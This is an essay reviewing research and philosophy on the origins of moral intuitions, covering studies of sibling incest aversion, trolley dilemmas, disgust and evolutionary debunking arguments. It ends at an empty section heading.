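### Growing up with a brother or sister

These studies measured marriage and attraction, not moral judgement. In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) asked 186 Californian students to rank 19 acts from least to most wrong, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. The researchers analysed 112 students who had an opposite-sex sibling. Those who had lived with such siblings for longer before the age of 18 tended to rank sibling incest as worse (a correlation of 0.29).

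The researchers checked several other explanations. Years spent with a same-sex sibling didn't predict condemnation (the correlation was 0.01), as they should have if a traditional family were the real cause. Accounting for the parents' attitudes to sex didn't weaken the result. Genetic relatedness didn't predict condemnation once the researchers had accounted for years of living together. Among 13 students whose opposite-sex siblings were all adopted or step-siblings, the correlation between years of living together and condemnation was 0.61, though a sample that small can't give a precise estimate.

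Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the aversion to sibling incest depends on years spent together, whatever a person believes about who is related to whom. If so, facts about kinship would not change the aversion. But their evidence concerns what students knew about their own siblings, and it doesn't show that people would still condemn Julie and Mark after learning that the two were unrelated.

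The effect was also fairly small. In the researchers' full statistical model, years of living together explained about 11% of the variation in how students ranked incest. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings still gave it an average rank of 9.4 out of 19, compared with 11.5 for those who had. So living with a sibling may make people condemn incest more strongly, but they can condemn it without that experience.

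Later studies have found inconsistent effects:

- Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, asked Chinese students how comfortable and how disgusted they would feel about a couple who were siblings. Among 75 men, most of whom had an older sister, those within three years of their sister's age were more averse, at 9.9 against 7.2 on a scale from 2 to 14. The age gap made no significant difference among women or among men with a younger sister.
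- *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the opposite of the Californian result. Years spent with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement, while years spent with an opposite-sex sibling did not.
- Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults about what they had done. People who had lived in closer proximity to a sibling were less likely to report sexual contact, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Those factors included disgust and sexual interest, through which Westermarck's mechanism is supposed to work, so the result doesn't count strongly against him.

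*When sentimental rules collide* (Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, 2011) found no sign of Westermarck's effect in dilemmas about using incest to prevent harm. In one, a woman will almost certainly be paralysed from the waist down unless her twin brother has sex with her, and he refuses. The 84 students' views about the downsides predicted whether they thought a refusal was right, but the number of years they had lived with an opposite-sex sibling did not.

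This isn't a failed replication of the Californian study, because a person can strongly condemn ordinary incest and still think that preventing paralysis matters more. The question about costs also told students to include effects on "emotional and spiritual health", so someone appalled by incest could have counted the incest itself as a cost. Her answer would then partly restate her verdict.

Royzman and colleagues also cite their own 2009 experiment, which is closer to the ordinary case. In it, beliefs about harm, not disgust, predicted who treated sibling incest as a moral matter. Disgust may even come after the judgement. *You make me sick* (Royzman, Leeman and Sabini, 2008) found evidence that judging sibling incest immoral can itself cause nausea and loss of appetite.

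### From avoiding incest to condemning it

Westermarck's theory traces the incest taboo to an instinctive aversion to sex with people one grew up with. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, argues that the theory fails because it doesn't explain why the taboo is specifically about siblings, or why it applies to other people's behaviour as well as one's own. Even a strong aversion to sex with one's own brother wouldn't explain the second point, since plenty of people can't stand oysters but don't think it wrong for others to eat them.

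One reply to the first objection is that people naturally think of those they grew up with as brothers and sisters, and so mistake kinship for the source of their aversion. Cofnas answers that "brother" and "sister" may be such important categories only because societies already had rules about them. In reply to the second objection, defenders of Westermarck suggest that people who imagine someone else's incest feel disgust on that person's behalf and then condemn the act. This would require disgust to make people judge an otherwise acceptable act wrong, and the experiments with bad smells and hypnosis give little support for that.

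In two surveys published in 2012, Lieberman and Lobel tested whether people from kibbutzim, 49 in all, judged sex between peers more harshly if they had spent more years with their own peers. They did not in one survey but did in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. When people in the second survey ranked ten acts, they placed sex between siblings about five places worse than sex between peers, although kibbutz children spent far more time with their peers than with their siblings. They seem to have condemned incest mainly because the couple were siblings, which fits a learned rule better than an instinct about childhood companions.

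Cofnas thinks it more likely that people noticed the birth defects caused by inbreeding and made a rule against it. Many societies have had no rule about sibling incest, and commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred marrying siblings for at least two and a half centuries. Wolf, in *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, also gives separate explanations for avoidance and the taboo, although he accepts Westermarck's account of avoidance.

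The aversion may still play a smaller role, since people may find it easier to adopt and keep a rule against something few want to do anyway. But the claim that the aversion created the taboo is still a conjecture, while the harm that inbreeding does to children is well established.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say this is acceptable. In the *footbridge* dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. Most people say this is wrong, although one person dies and five survive in both cases.

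Greene attributes the difference to the emotional alarm in his dual-process model, which goes off at the thought of pushing someone but not of turning a switch. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), he and his colleagues investigated what sets off the alarm by varying how the bystander uses the man on the bridge.

| What the bystander does | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Pushes the man with his hands | 31% |
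| Pushes the man with a pole | 33% |
| Drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch beside him | 59% |
| Drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch further away | 63% |

People's judgments depended on *personal force*, meaning that the bystander's own muscles directly move the victim. Touching the man or standing near him made almost no difference. Personal force mattered mainly when the death was the means of saving the five. Most people approved when the bystander had to knock the man off the bridge on his way to a switch, even though that also involved personal force.

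Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries, in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, and found an effect of personal force in every group of countries they compared. This makes personal force one of the best-supported drivers of a moral intuition. The finding describes how people make these judgements now, but doesn't explain why they came to make them that way.

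Greene suggests that an alarm against violence would have evolved to respond to hitting and pushing, because our ancestors could hurt each other in those ways but not by operating machines. This is plausible but hard to test.

In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), the psychologist Fiery Cushman offers a learning-based explanation of moral intuitions. He borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. One way to choose is to look ahead to the likely outcomes of each action. Another, which takes less computation, is to store a value for the action itself, based on how it has turned out before. A child who pushes other children sees them cry and gets scolded, so pushing comes to feel bad. The feeling persists even in the rare case where a push would save five lives. On this account, flipping a railway switch doesn't prompt the same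 feeling because hardly anyone has had similar experiences with switches.

An experiment by Cushman and colleagues fits this account. They asked people to carry out pretend violence, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun. The participants' blood vessels constricted more when they did this than when they watched somebody else do it, even though they knew nobody would be hurt. So people seem to dislike the action itself, apart from its results. The experiment can't show whether they inherited that dislike, learned it, or inherited a tendency to learn it quickly.

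### Does reflection favour saving more people?

The dual-process model also implies that people who would push the man reach this utilitarian answer by controlled reasoning. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and his colleagues gave people a distracting task while they judged dilemmas. The task slowed utilitarian answers but not the others, as expected if only utilitarian answers needed effort. However, it didn't make utilitarian answers less common.

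Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to increase reflection instead. In their first experiment, some people solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging moral dilemmas, and others solved the puzzles afterwards. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. People who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian judgements, apparently because the puzzles had taught them to distrust their first thought.

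This result hasn't held up. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, by Cova and colleagues in 2018 and Boyce and colleagues in 2023. Both failed. In the later one, people who saw the puzzles first did not give stronger utilitarian responses. (The original paper's second experiment, which used an argument about the origin of disgust at incest, is a separate matter.)

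Other evidence suggests that utilitarian answers don't need much reflection. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, asked people to answer dilemmas twice, first under time pressure while doing a distracting task and then with time to think. Most of those who ended with the utilitarian answer had already given it the first time.

The incest dilemmas also raise a problem for Greene. Royzman and colleagues argue that his model implies the stronger feeling should win when two emotions conflict, as disgust at incest and sympathy for the twin do. Their results don't fit that prediction.

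The evidence that personal force affects moral judgement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reflection makes people utilitarian. The model may well be right that two considerations compete in the footbridge case, but its claim that one is quick and emotional while the other is slow and reasoned is doubtful.

### What disgust may have evolved to do

Disgust very probably evolved to protect people from disease. Faeces, corpses and sexual fluids disgust people in many cultures, and all can carry harmful microbes. Other animals avoid corpses too. Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013), in *Disgust*, propose that disgust evolved to do two other jobs. Sexual disgust steers people away from partners with whom they would have less healthy children, such as close relatives. Expressing moral disgust shows others that one condemns somebody who has broken a rule, and Tybur and colleagues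 think this benefits the person expressing it.

According to an older theory, which Haidt helped develop, disgust began as a way of rejecting bad food and later came to protect people from reminders that they are animals. Tybur and colleagues object that animals also breathe, sleep and care for their young, and these activities disgust nobody. Under the theory, an activity seems to qualify as a reminder of our animal nature only if it already disgusts us.

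This is a good objection to the older theory, but it isn't evidence for the two additional functions. The case for sexual disgust depends partly on evidence about incest, which is mixed. The case for moral disgust is even weaker, because people who say a fraud disgusts them may simply be angry. Both proposals are best read as testable hypotheses.

### How much natural selection explains

Some philosophers make much broader claims about evolution and morality, and then ask what those claims imply about whether moral beliefs are justified. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy examine the biology that two of these philosophers rely on.

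Richard Joyce argues that natural selection gave humans a special capacity for moral judgement because it helped them cooperate. Someone who is tempted to eat food she has promised to share is more likely to resist if she thinks eating it would be wrong. Levy and Levy reply that people also need to resist temptation when storing food for the winter, so it is unclear why only cooperation should have produced a special kind of judgement. They add that people in different cultures draw the line between moral rules and conventions in very different places, and that brain imaging has found no region that is active in all moral judgements and in nothing else. The imaging evidence is the weakest of these points because, as Levy and Levy acknowledge, selection could have put existing parts of the brain to a new use.

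Sharon Street's claim is about the content of morality. She argues that selection strongly influenced what people value, which is why they think they have reason to help their families and to return favours. On families, she appeals to *kin selection*, the theory that genes can spread by making their carriers help relatives who share them. Selection favours an act of help if

rB − C > 0,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both measured in reproductive success), and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is 0.5. If helping a brother costs 1 unit, selection favours it only if he gains more than 2. If he would gain 1.5, the result is −0.25, and selection favours refusing. Kin selection therefore predicts conflict between relatives as well as help, and doesn't straightforwardly predict a belief that one should help one's family.

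Kin selection is a theory of behaviour, and a worker ant can help her sisters without having any views about duty. Cofnas similarly distinguishes an instinct to favour my own children from the principle that all parents should favour theirs. Many societies even have rules against nepotism.

Levy and Levy think that culture explains most of the content of morality. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed greatly within a few centuries or even decades, which is much too fast for genetic evolution. This is strong evidence that culture can change moral beliefs, and Street accepts that culture can pull people away from their evolved tendencies. These changes are weaker evidence that culture explains the beliefs that haven't changed.

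But even beliefs found everywhere need not come from natural selection. Every society may restrict violence in some way, but societies differ enormously over whom their members are allowed to hurt and when. They may share only a rule against hurting people indiscriminately. Levy and Levy compare this rule to covering one's head in the sun, which people everywhere might do simply because it is a sensible solution to a common problem.

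## The argument that an intuition's origin is a reason to revise it

Suppose that scientists agreed about what had produced a particular moral intuition. People who have the intuition would still have to decide whether to trust it any less. A *debunking argument* concludes that they should, because of how they came to have it:

1. A certain process produced the intuition.
2. The process is *off-track*, meaning that it would have produced the same intuition whether or not the intuition was true.
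3. When people learn that a belief came from an off-track process, the belief loses the support it had.
4. They should therefore discount the intuition.

Scientists can test whether a process produced an intuition, but they can't show by experiment alone that the process is unreliable, because that depends on what makes an act wrong. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give racial bias as an example. If race influences people's judgements of blame, this counts against those judgements only because race has nothing to do with how blameworthy someone is. That is a moral claim, though hardly anybody disputes it. So a good debunking argument needs a moral premise as well as scientific evidence.

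The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, explains debunking in terms of *defeaters*, which are reasons to stop believing something one was previously justified in believing. Suppose a woman believes that a meeting starts at noon because she wrote "noon" in her diary. If the organiser tells her that it starts at one, she has a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think her belief is false. If she instead finds out that her son has been changing the times in her diary at random, she has an *undercutting* defeater. She has lost her reason to believe the meeting is at noon, but it might still be.

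Debunking arguments offer undercutting defeaters. Someone who stops trusting her intuition about Julie and Mark, and has no other reason for her verdict, should suspend judgement rather than conclude that the siblings did nothing wrong.

### An alarm that responds to harmless cases too

A constructed example shows what is wrong with an off-track process. Imagine an emotional alarm that sounds in 90% of cases of sex between siblings, and sounds just as often when the sex harms nobody as when it harms someone. Diane hears about a brother and sister and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that what they did was harmful. Then her alarm sounds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm is now

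(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3.

The alarm has given Diane no evidence about harm. If it had sounded in only 30% of harmless cases, the probability of harm would have risen to 0.56. And if she already knew that the case was harmless, the alarm couldn't show that the case was wrong despite being harmless, because it also sounds in harmless cases.

Such an alarm could still be useful. If sex between siblings is often harmful, and the alarm rarely goes off for anything else, it steers people away from a risky kind of act. But once Diane knows that the two are siblings, the alarm gives her no further information.

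All of this assumes that sex between siblings is wrong only when it does harm, which many people would deny. If it is wrong even when no one suffers, an alarm that sounds in 90% of cases detects wrongdoing well, and it should sound regardless of harm. To call the alarm off-track, Diane needs a reason to think that only harm matters here, and she can't get that from studying the alarm.

### Selective arguments

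Some philosophers use debunking arguments against only particular groups of intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2005) did this with the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Philosophers had spent decades looking for a principle that would justify turning the trolley but not pushing the man. One suggestion was that pushing him uses him as a means. Singer replied with a case where the side track loops back towards the five, and a large man lying on the loop will stop the trolley. Turning the trolley then also uses him as a means, yet most people still approve.

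Singer thinks the search for a principle is pointless. Like Greene, he thinks the emotional alarm evolved when people could hurt each other only at close quarters. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or has been possible only for the last two hundred years.

He also uses the argument against *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they cohere. John Rawls, who made the method famous, compared it to testing a scientific theory against data. Critics of utilitarianism like the method because they can point to cases where utilitarianism conflicts with what most people think. In one case, a sheriff could stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man.

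Singer thinks the comparison with science is a mistake. A scientific theory has to explain the data, but a moral theory has to tell people what to do, and it needn't explain why they think as they do. A historian may be better placed to explain that. For example, people who have given up Christianity may still have intuitions about abortion and euthanasia that they learned from Christian parents and teachers. Singer sees little point in building a theory to fit intuitions like these, or ones that evolved to suit life in small groups.

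Singer has no objection to the *wide* form of reflective equilibrium that Norman Daniels defended, in which people also consider any grounds for distrusting their intuitions, if it allows them to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs. He thinks, though, that it is then no longer a distinctive method. This large concession removes much of the dispute, because anyone who uses the wide method can treat a debunking argument as one more thing to take into account. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium partly by examining the method Singer uses in *Practical Ethics*. That approach is sensible, since utilitarians also need starting points, and it is hard to see how they could choose them without relying on what seems true to them.

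In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Lott (2016) describes and rejects two of Greene's arguments of this kind. The first, which Greene calls the *direct route*, starts from a case of incest. Joe and Jane, siblings who grew up apart, meet and fall in love as adults, and take precautions against having children. Greene supposes that people condemn them because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects. He concludes that if birth defects aren't a concern here, and there is no other reason to condemn Joe and Jane, people ought not to condemn them.

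Greene's *indirect route* is more ambitious. It starts from his dual-process model, in which deontological judgements come mainly from automatic emotional responses. Automatic responses work well only if the experience of the individual, the culture or the species has shaped them, so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked well on unfamiliar problems. Greene suggests two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about it without seeming to disagree about the facts. He concludes that people should rely more on reasoning for such problems, and that this favours consequentialism.

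The evidence that consequentialist judgements need more reasoning is mixed, as the experiments on reflection showed. It is also doubtful that disagreement about a moral problem is a sign that the problem is unfamiliar. People have lied to spare their friends' feelings for thousands of years, and they can still disagree about whether such a lie is wrong while agreeing on what it will do.

In *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly makes a narrower argument, about disgust. He thinks disgust combines two mechanisms, one that evolved to keep people from eating poisons and another that evolved to protect them from parasites and disease. Later it also came to support social norms and boundaries between groups, but it kept its old features, such as a readiness to treat harmless things as contaminated. That readiness is sensible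 with germs, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, but in morality it produces irrational worries about taint and pollution. Kelly adds that people differ a great deal in what disgusts them.

Kelly concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgement, though something else may justify it. He considers a person with a "perfectly tuned" sense of disgust, who feels it at wrong acts and nothing else. Even her disgust wouldn't justify her judgements, he says, because we could only call it perfectly tuned by relying on some other standard of right and wrong. This argument seems hasty, because someone who checked a thermometer against a better one could reasonably rely on it afterwards, and she might rely on a well-tested sense of disgust in the same way. Kelly could fairly answer that nobody's disgust has passed such a test.

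### Global arguments

Sharon Street and Richard Joyce think that facts about evolution undermine moral beliefs in general. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, restates their argument and tries to repair it. He contrasts the moral sense with vision. Natural selection favoured eyes that produce true beliefs, because animals that saw food and predators accurately left more descendants. But on the usual account, selection favoured a moral sense because it helped small groups to cooperate. If moral truths don't depend on what anybody thinks, a sense that evolved for cooperation would detect them only by a remarkable coincidence.

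Joyce compares a person in this position to someone who believes a historical claim only because she took a pill that caused the belief. The claim may be true, but once she knows about the pill, she has no grounds for believing or denying it.

However, the argument Koon defends concludes only that moral beliefs are unjustified *if moral realism is true*, and he hopes readers will give up realism and keep their moral beliefs. Someone who does so can condemn Julie and Mark as firmly as before, as long as she stops thinking of the wrongness as a fact independent of human minds. The argument would then have changed her view of what morality is without changing any moral intuition. Only someone who accepts the argument and remains a realist would have to doubt that verdict, along with all her other moral verdicts.

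### Did that process really produce the intuition?

Kumar and May argue that anyone who tries to debunk a large class of moral beliefs faces a dilemma. The debunker must show both that a particular process is the main basis of the beliefs and that the process is a bad one, but evidence for one of these claims tends to undermine the other.

*Framing effects*, which are changes in people's answers caused by the wording or order of questions, are an example of a bad process with too little influence. Nobody thinks that wording or order makes an act right or wrong, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects to challenge the reliability of moral intuitions. But Kumar and May cite an analysis in which roughly 80% of the intuitions open to framing effects stayed the same, even when the analysis excluded studies that found no effect. They know of no experiment in which rewording the question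 made people approve of deliberately poisoning an innocent colleague.

The same difficulty affects the argument against disgust. A bad smell is obviously a poor guide to right and wrong, but it has little or no influence on moral judgement. Disgust at the act itself may have more influence, but it may also be a response to something morally relevant about the act, in which case it isn't clearly a bad guide.

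A debunker could argue for a weaker conclusion. If a fifth of people's answers to a difficult dilemma depend on its wording, each person has some reason to be less confident in their answer. Kumar and May accept this and deny only that people would have to give up their answers.

### Is the process off-track?

The dilemma takes a different form with evolution. Natural selection long ago shaped the concerns by which people now judge acts, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and these are clearly relevant to morality. Judging acts by how many descendants they would produce would be a bad method, but nobody does that.

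Kumar and May suggest that evolution may have shaped moral intuitions much as a parent shapes his child's by punishing her whenever he is angry. Described that way, the punishment seems to have nothing to do with right and wrong. But if he usually gets angry when people lie, steal or hit each other, she can learn a good deal about morality from it. Similarly, if morality consists even partly in something like the Golden Rule, then a process that made people care about reciprocity and each other's welfare led them towards moral truth.

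A debunker will object that Kumar and May are using moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs. Drawing on Katia Vavova, they answer that the debunker has to use some too. If we set aside everything we believe about right and wrong, then for all we know, our only duty might be to stare at the sun all day, blinking every other second. Without those beliefs, Vavova says, "we have no idea what morality is about", so we can't tell whether evolution pushed us towards the truth or away from it. Likewise, to say that Diane's alarm was off-track, someone first had to assume that only harm makes sex between siblings wrong.

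This objection is much more damaging to global arguments than to selective ones. A selective debunker can keep most moral beliefs and use them to test the rest, but a global debunker has put all of them in doubt.

Pointing out that an intuition comes from emotion doesn't show that it is off-track either. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, considers two arguments Singer might be making that it does. The first is that an emotional response to an act doesn't make the act wrong, so it can't be evidence that the act is wrong. But a thermometer is evidence of a room's temperature even though it doesn't make the room warm. The second is that emotions are often misleading about morality, as when the sight of open-heart surgery disgusts people. Killoren replies that people disgusted by surgery don't usually think the surgeon is doing wrong, whereas they do think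 it wrong to push the man off the bridge. The two emotions must differ in some way, and the difference may affect how reliable they are.

Killoren doubts that psychologists could show intuitions to be worthless just by describing how they arise. Whatever the mechanism is, it will produce the intuitions people already have, and those will seem plausible to them. He adds that this isn't evidence that the mechanism is reliable.

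### Intuitions as the products of learning

The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuitions more directly. Kumar and May report that he thinks the emotional system behind them draws on competence and knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Like Stanley and colleagues, he suggests that people who condemn Julie and Mark may be responding to the risk the siblings took. On this account, Diane's alarm sounds in cases that caused no harm because they were still dangerous, and a moral judgement often should respond to risk rather than outcomes.

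If Railton is right, these intuitions aren't off-track, and Greene is wrong to treat them as rigid leftovers from the past. Royzman's participants expressed doubts about the story, which gives Railton some support but doesn't show that they had learned about the risk from experience. Few people can have seen what happens to siblings who sleep together, so most would have had to hear about it from others.

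*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies to Railton, and to James Woodward and John Allman, who defend a similar view. It accepts that intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but denies that philosophers may therefore appeal to them without giving reasons to trust them. In a hypothetical case, a boy grows up in a town where adults scold him whenever he plays with children of another race, and smile when he avoids them. Even a learning system that works perfectly will quickly give him the intuition that racial mixing is wrong, because the adults he learns from are bad teachers.

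To judge whether to trust a learned intuition, one has to know what feedback shaped it and whether that feedback had anything to do with right and wrong. Someone who has often seen betrayal hurt people has good reason to trust her intuitions about betrayal. But she may have no such experience to support her intuitions about a sexual practice she has only heard people condemn.

### Does a bad origin remove a belief's support?

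Critics sometimes accuse debunkers of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The accusation is fair if the debunker concludes that the belief is false. It is also fair if the person has other reasons for the belief. For example, a woman whose childhood dog bit her may now object to teasing dogs because it makes them suffer. But a careful debunker claims only that the origin removes whatever support the intuition itself provided.

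Some philosophers go further and deny that a belief's evolutionary history could ever affect its justification. Koon answers them with a thought experiment. In 2988, human explorers meet aliens who are very like humans but never enter certain large regions of their planet. The aliens feel obligated to stay out. When the explorers ask why, the aliens say that the regions are forbidden and seem puzzled by the question.

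The explorers find only lead underground. They work out that the zones once held radioactive thorium, which would have damaged the aliens' reproductive cells but not their health. Natural selection therefore favoured aliens who stayed away, and their descendants still feel obliged to, though the thorium has long since decayed. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they can't reasonably go on believing in the obligation as before. That seems right, and it shows that a moral belief's origin can sometimes undermine it.

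But the thought experiment supports the global argument less than Koon wants. The aliens have no reason for their rule except that the zones are forbidden, whereas people who think cruelty is wrong can point to what it does to its victims. The aliens are much more like someone who admits that Julie and Mark harmed nobody, has no other objection, and still says that what they did was just wrong. The thought experiment therefore best supports selective arguments against intuitions like that person's.

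Koon also explains why a bad origin should matter. Evidence that one's own judgement may be unreliable is a kind of *higher-order evidence*, which concerns how well one has judged a question and may not bear on the question itself. A pilot has such evidence when she learns that thin air may be clouding her mind. She can't reassure herself by repeating her fuel calculation in the same air, and should look for a check that doesn't depend on her present state of mind. Koon adopts *calibrationism*, the view that people should set their confidence by what independent evidence indicates about their reliability. He argues that moral beliefs fail this test under realism, because we can't check the moral sense without relying on it or on something equally doubtful.

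Koon and Vavova disagree about how much of morality one may take for granted. If people may use none of their moral beliefs, they can't show that their moral sense is reliable, but they also can't say what a reliable one would look like. If they may use the beliefs they are most sure of, their moral sense as a whole looks reasonably reliable. The pilot doesn't have this problem, because she can radio someone on the ground.

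Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, questions whether moral arguments rest on intuitions. When Anne argues from the premise that it is wrong to push the man off the bridge, her premise is about pushing him, not about whether she or other people find it wrong. She may also have inferred it, without noticing, from other moral beliefs she already holds. If so, discrediting her emotional response does not necessarily undermine her reasons. This is a good reason not to assume that an intuition has no reasons supporting it. But a person can be wrong about what her belief rests on, and if Anne's does rest on a feeling about muscular force, it doesn't matter that she never mentions the feeling.

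### Could people easily have had other intuitions?

Most evolutionary debunkers emphasise that natural selection didn't favour moral beliefs for being true. Mogensen argues that this doesn't undermine the beliefs, and proposes that debunkers appeal instead to accidents of ancestry, which he thinks explain some of humans' moral beliefs. He compares these accidents to the one that gave whales horizontal tails, which are no better suited to the sea than the vertical tails of fish. Whales have them because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Similarly, an intelligent species descended from solitary hunters might have felt little loyalty to family or group, and been as sure of its moral outlook as humans are of theirs.

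This turns the argument about origins into an argument about disagreement. If equally thoughtful beings could have had different intuitions, it is hard to say why ours should be right. The argument about disagreement seems to avoid Vavova's objection, since it requires no assumption about what makes an act wrong.

The argument assumes that disagreement is a reason for doubt, which Harman denies. On her view, if Anne's belief was justified before she learned that others disagreed, it remains justified, and she may conclude that they are mistaken. Disagreement from a merely possible species would give Anne even less reason to worry. But someone equally sure that pushing the man is right could reason the same way, and neither can tell just by feeling sure which of them started out justified. It seems more reasonable for both to become somewhat less confident, which Harman mentions as a more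 moderate alternative to her own view.

### Does the science do any work?

Selim Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) makes an objection that applies even if every premise is true. To show that people shouldn't distinguish between pushing a man and dropping him through a trapdoor, one has to claim that personal force doesn't matter morally. Berker points out that no brain scan supports this claim. It comes from moral reflection, which he thinks provides all the support for the argument.

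That is partly right, but few people would guess from reflection alone that personal force affects their judgements. Greene gives a clearer case, which Lott accepts within limits. Capital juries are sensitive to race and ought not to be, so they sometimes decide badly. It is obvious that race should not influence juries, and the new information is that it does. Science therefore contributes to the argument, though it can be ordinary psychology, since a brain scan adds little if a questionnaire has already found the cause.

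Lott makes a related objection to Greene's argument about Joe and Jane. Whatever the origin of people's feelings about incest, they may condemn all of it if there is a good reason to, for example that it erodes important boundaries within families, and they should probably stop if there isn't. Lott concludes that the science could at most prompt someone to ask for a reason.

Greene had anticipated something like this. He says that by supposing there is no other reason to condemn Joe and Jane, he only rules out other justifications, so that people have to confront the emotional response behind their judgement. Lott isn't persuaded, but his objection is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that a moral judgement needs a further reason behind it. Someone asked why incest is wrong might cite the boundaries within families and, if asked why those matter, the misery that follows when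 they collapse. If she is then asked why misery is bad, she may have nothing to add except that it plainly is. People have to stop somewhere, and when they do, they seem to be trusting an intuition. Someone who stops at "incest is wrong" is doing the same thing earlier. It matters for her whether that intuition is trustworthy, and evidence about its origin can bear on that.

Lott's reply to the indirect route is stronger. Greene claims that deontological philosophers merely rationalise their intuitions. In 2008 he compared them to Alice, who says she values wit and kindness in the people she dates but likes every date taller than six foot four and none of the others. Greene later accepted that people's answers to trolley problems also depend on whether someone uses the victim as a means, which many deontologists have always said matters. So these deontologists can't be deceiving themselves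 in quite the way Alice does. In Greene's later argument, deontologists rationalise by adjusting their principles to fit their intuitions about cases.

Lott answers that some of them do more than that. Warren Quinn, for instance, argued that a person who uses a victim's death as a means treats the victim as material for his own plans, and that this is especially inappropriate among free and equal people. Greene can't dismiss this argument about how people should treat each other by showing that emotion drives quick answers to the footbridge dilemma. He would have to show that the same emotion also produced the ideal of equality that Quinn relies on, and Lott notes that Greene's data don't show this.

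### Can a debunker stop at some intuitions?

Singer and Greene want to discredit the intuition against pushing the man and keep the belief that suffering is bad. But natural selection can presumably explain that belief as well, since animals that didn't mind injury would have been less likely to survive. For this sort of reason, Guy Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments can't be used against some evaluative beliefs while sparing others. In his view, a successful argument of this kind would cause "a truly radical upheaval in our evaluative beliefs", and utilitarianism would survive it no better than its rivals.

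A utilitarian might reply that natural selection doesn't explain impartial concern. Singer writes that there is no evolutionary advantage in caring about others simply because they belong to the same species, so people who think a stranger's pain matters as much as their own may have reached this view by reasoning. But this reply defends only the idea of counting everyone equally, because evolution explains the belief that pain matters at all as easily as it explains loyalty to kin.

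Kahane's objection doesn't apply to Kelly, who doesn't claim that every evolutionary explanation of an intuition debunks it. Kelly objects to particular features of disgust, such as its tendency to arise when nothing is contaminated. To extend his argument to sympathy or a sense of fairness, he would have to show separately that they have comparable faults. Kahane's objection therefore works only against people whose whole case against an intuition is that natural selection shaped it.

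### Comparing two similar cases

Kumar and May recommend an even narrower kind of argument, aimed at a pair of judgements. Psychologists can rarely find everything that causes a moral judgement, but they are good at finding out why people judge two similar cases differently. If the reason is morally irrelevant, people aren't justified in keeping both judgements.

Kumar and May use the example of a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted about 65% of applications just after a meal and almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges were wrong to treat similar applicants differently, but this doesn't show whether they were too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full. Kumar and May warn that a single study is not enough to support such an argument. One would also have to check that the cases heard before a meal were as strong as those heard after.

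Greene's experiments provide a better-supported pair of cases, since far fewer people approved of pushing the man off the bridge than of dropping him through a trapdoor. In both versions he dies as a means of saving the five, so the principle against using people as means can't justify a difference. If personal force is morally irrelevant, someone who condemns the push and approves of the trapdoor has to change one of her answers, but the experiments don't settle which one. She could decide that both are permissible, as a utilitarian would, or that both are wrong.

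She might also argue that personal force is relevant when someone uses it to harm a person deliberately. Kumar and May point out that the law treats such attacks as a special kind of wrong. They also warn that a relevant difference can look irrelevant if someone describes it badly. For example, a policy that favours black applicants may seem to depend on skin colour, when its supporters have in mind a history of mistreatment.

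Sibling incest is harder to treat in this way. Suppose someone condemns Julie and Mark but sees nothing wrong when two old friends have sex once, even though the friends run the same risk of spoiling a close relationship. She judges the cases differently because Julie and Mark are brother and sister. If she thinks kinship matters only because of the risk of birth defects or damage to the family, she has to say which of these risks remains given the facts of the case. If she thinks kinship matters in itself, she can keep both judgements, and a critic would need a moral argument to show that she is wrong.

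## Whether learning an intuition's origin changes the judgement

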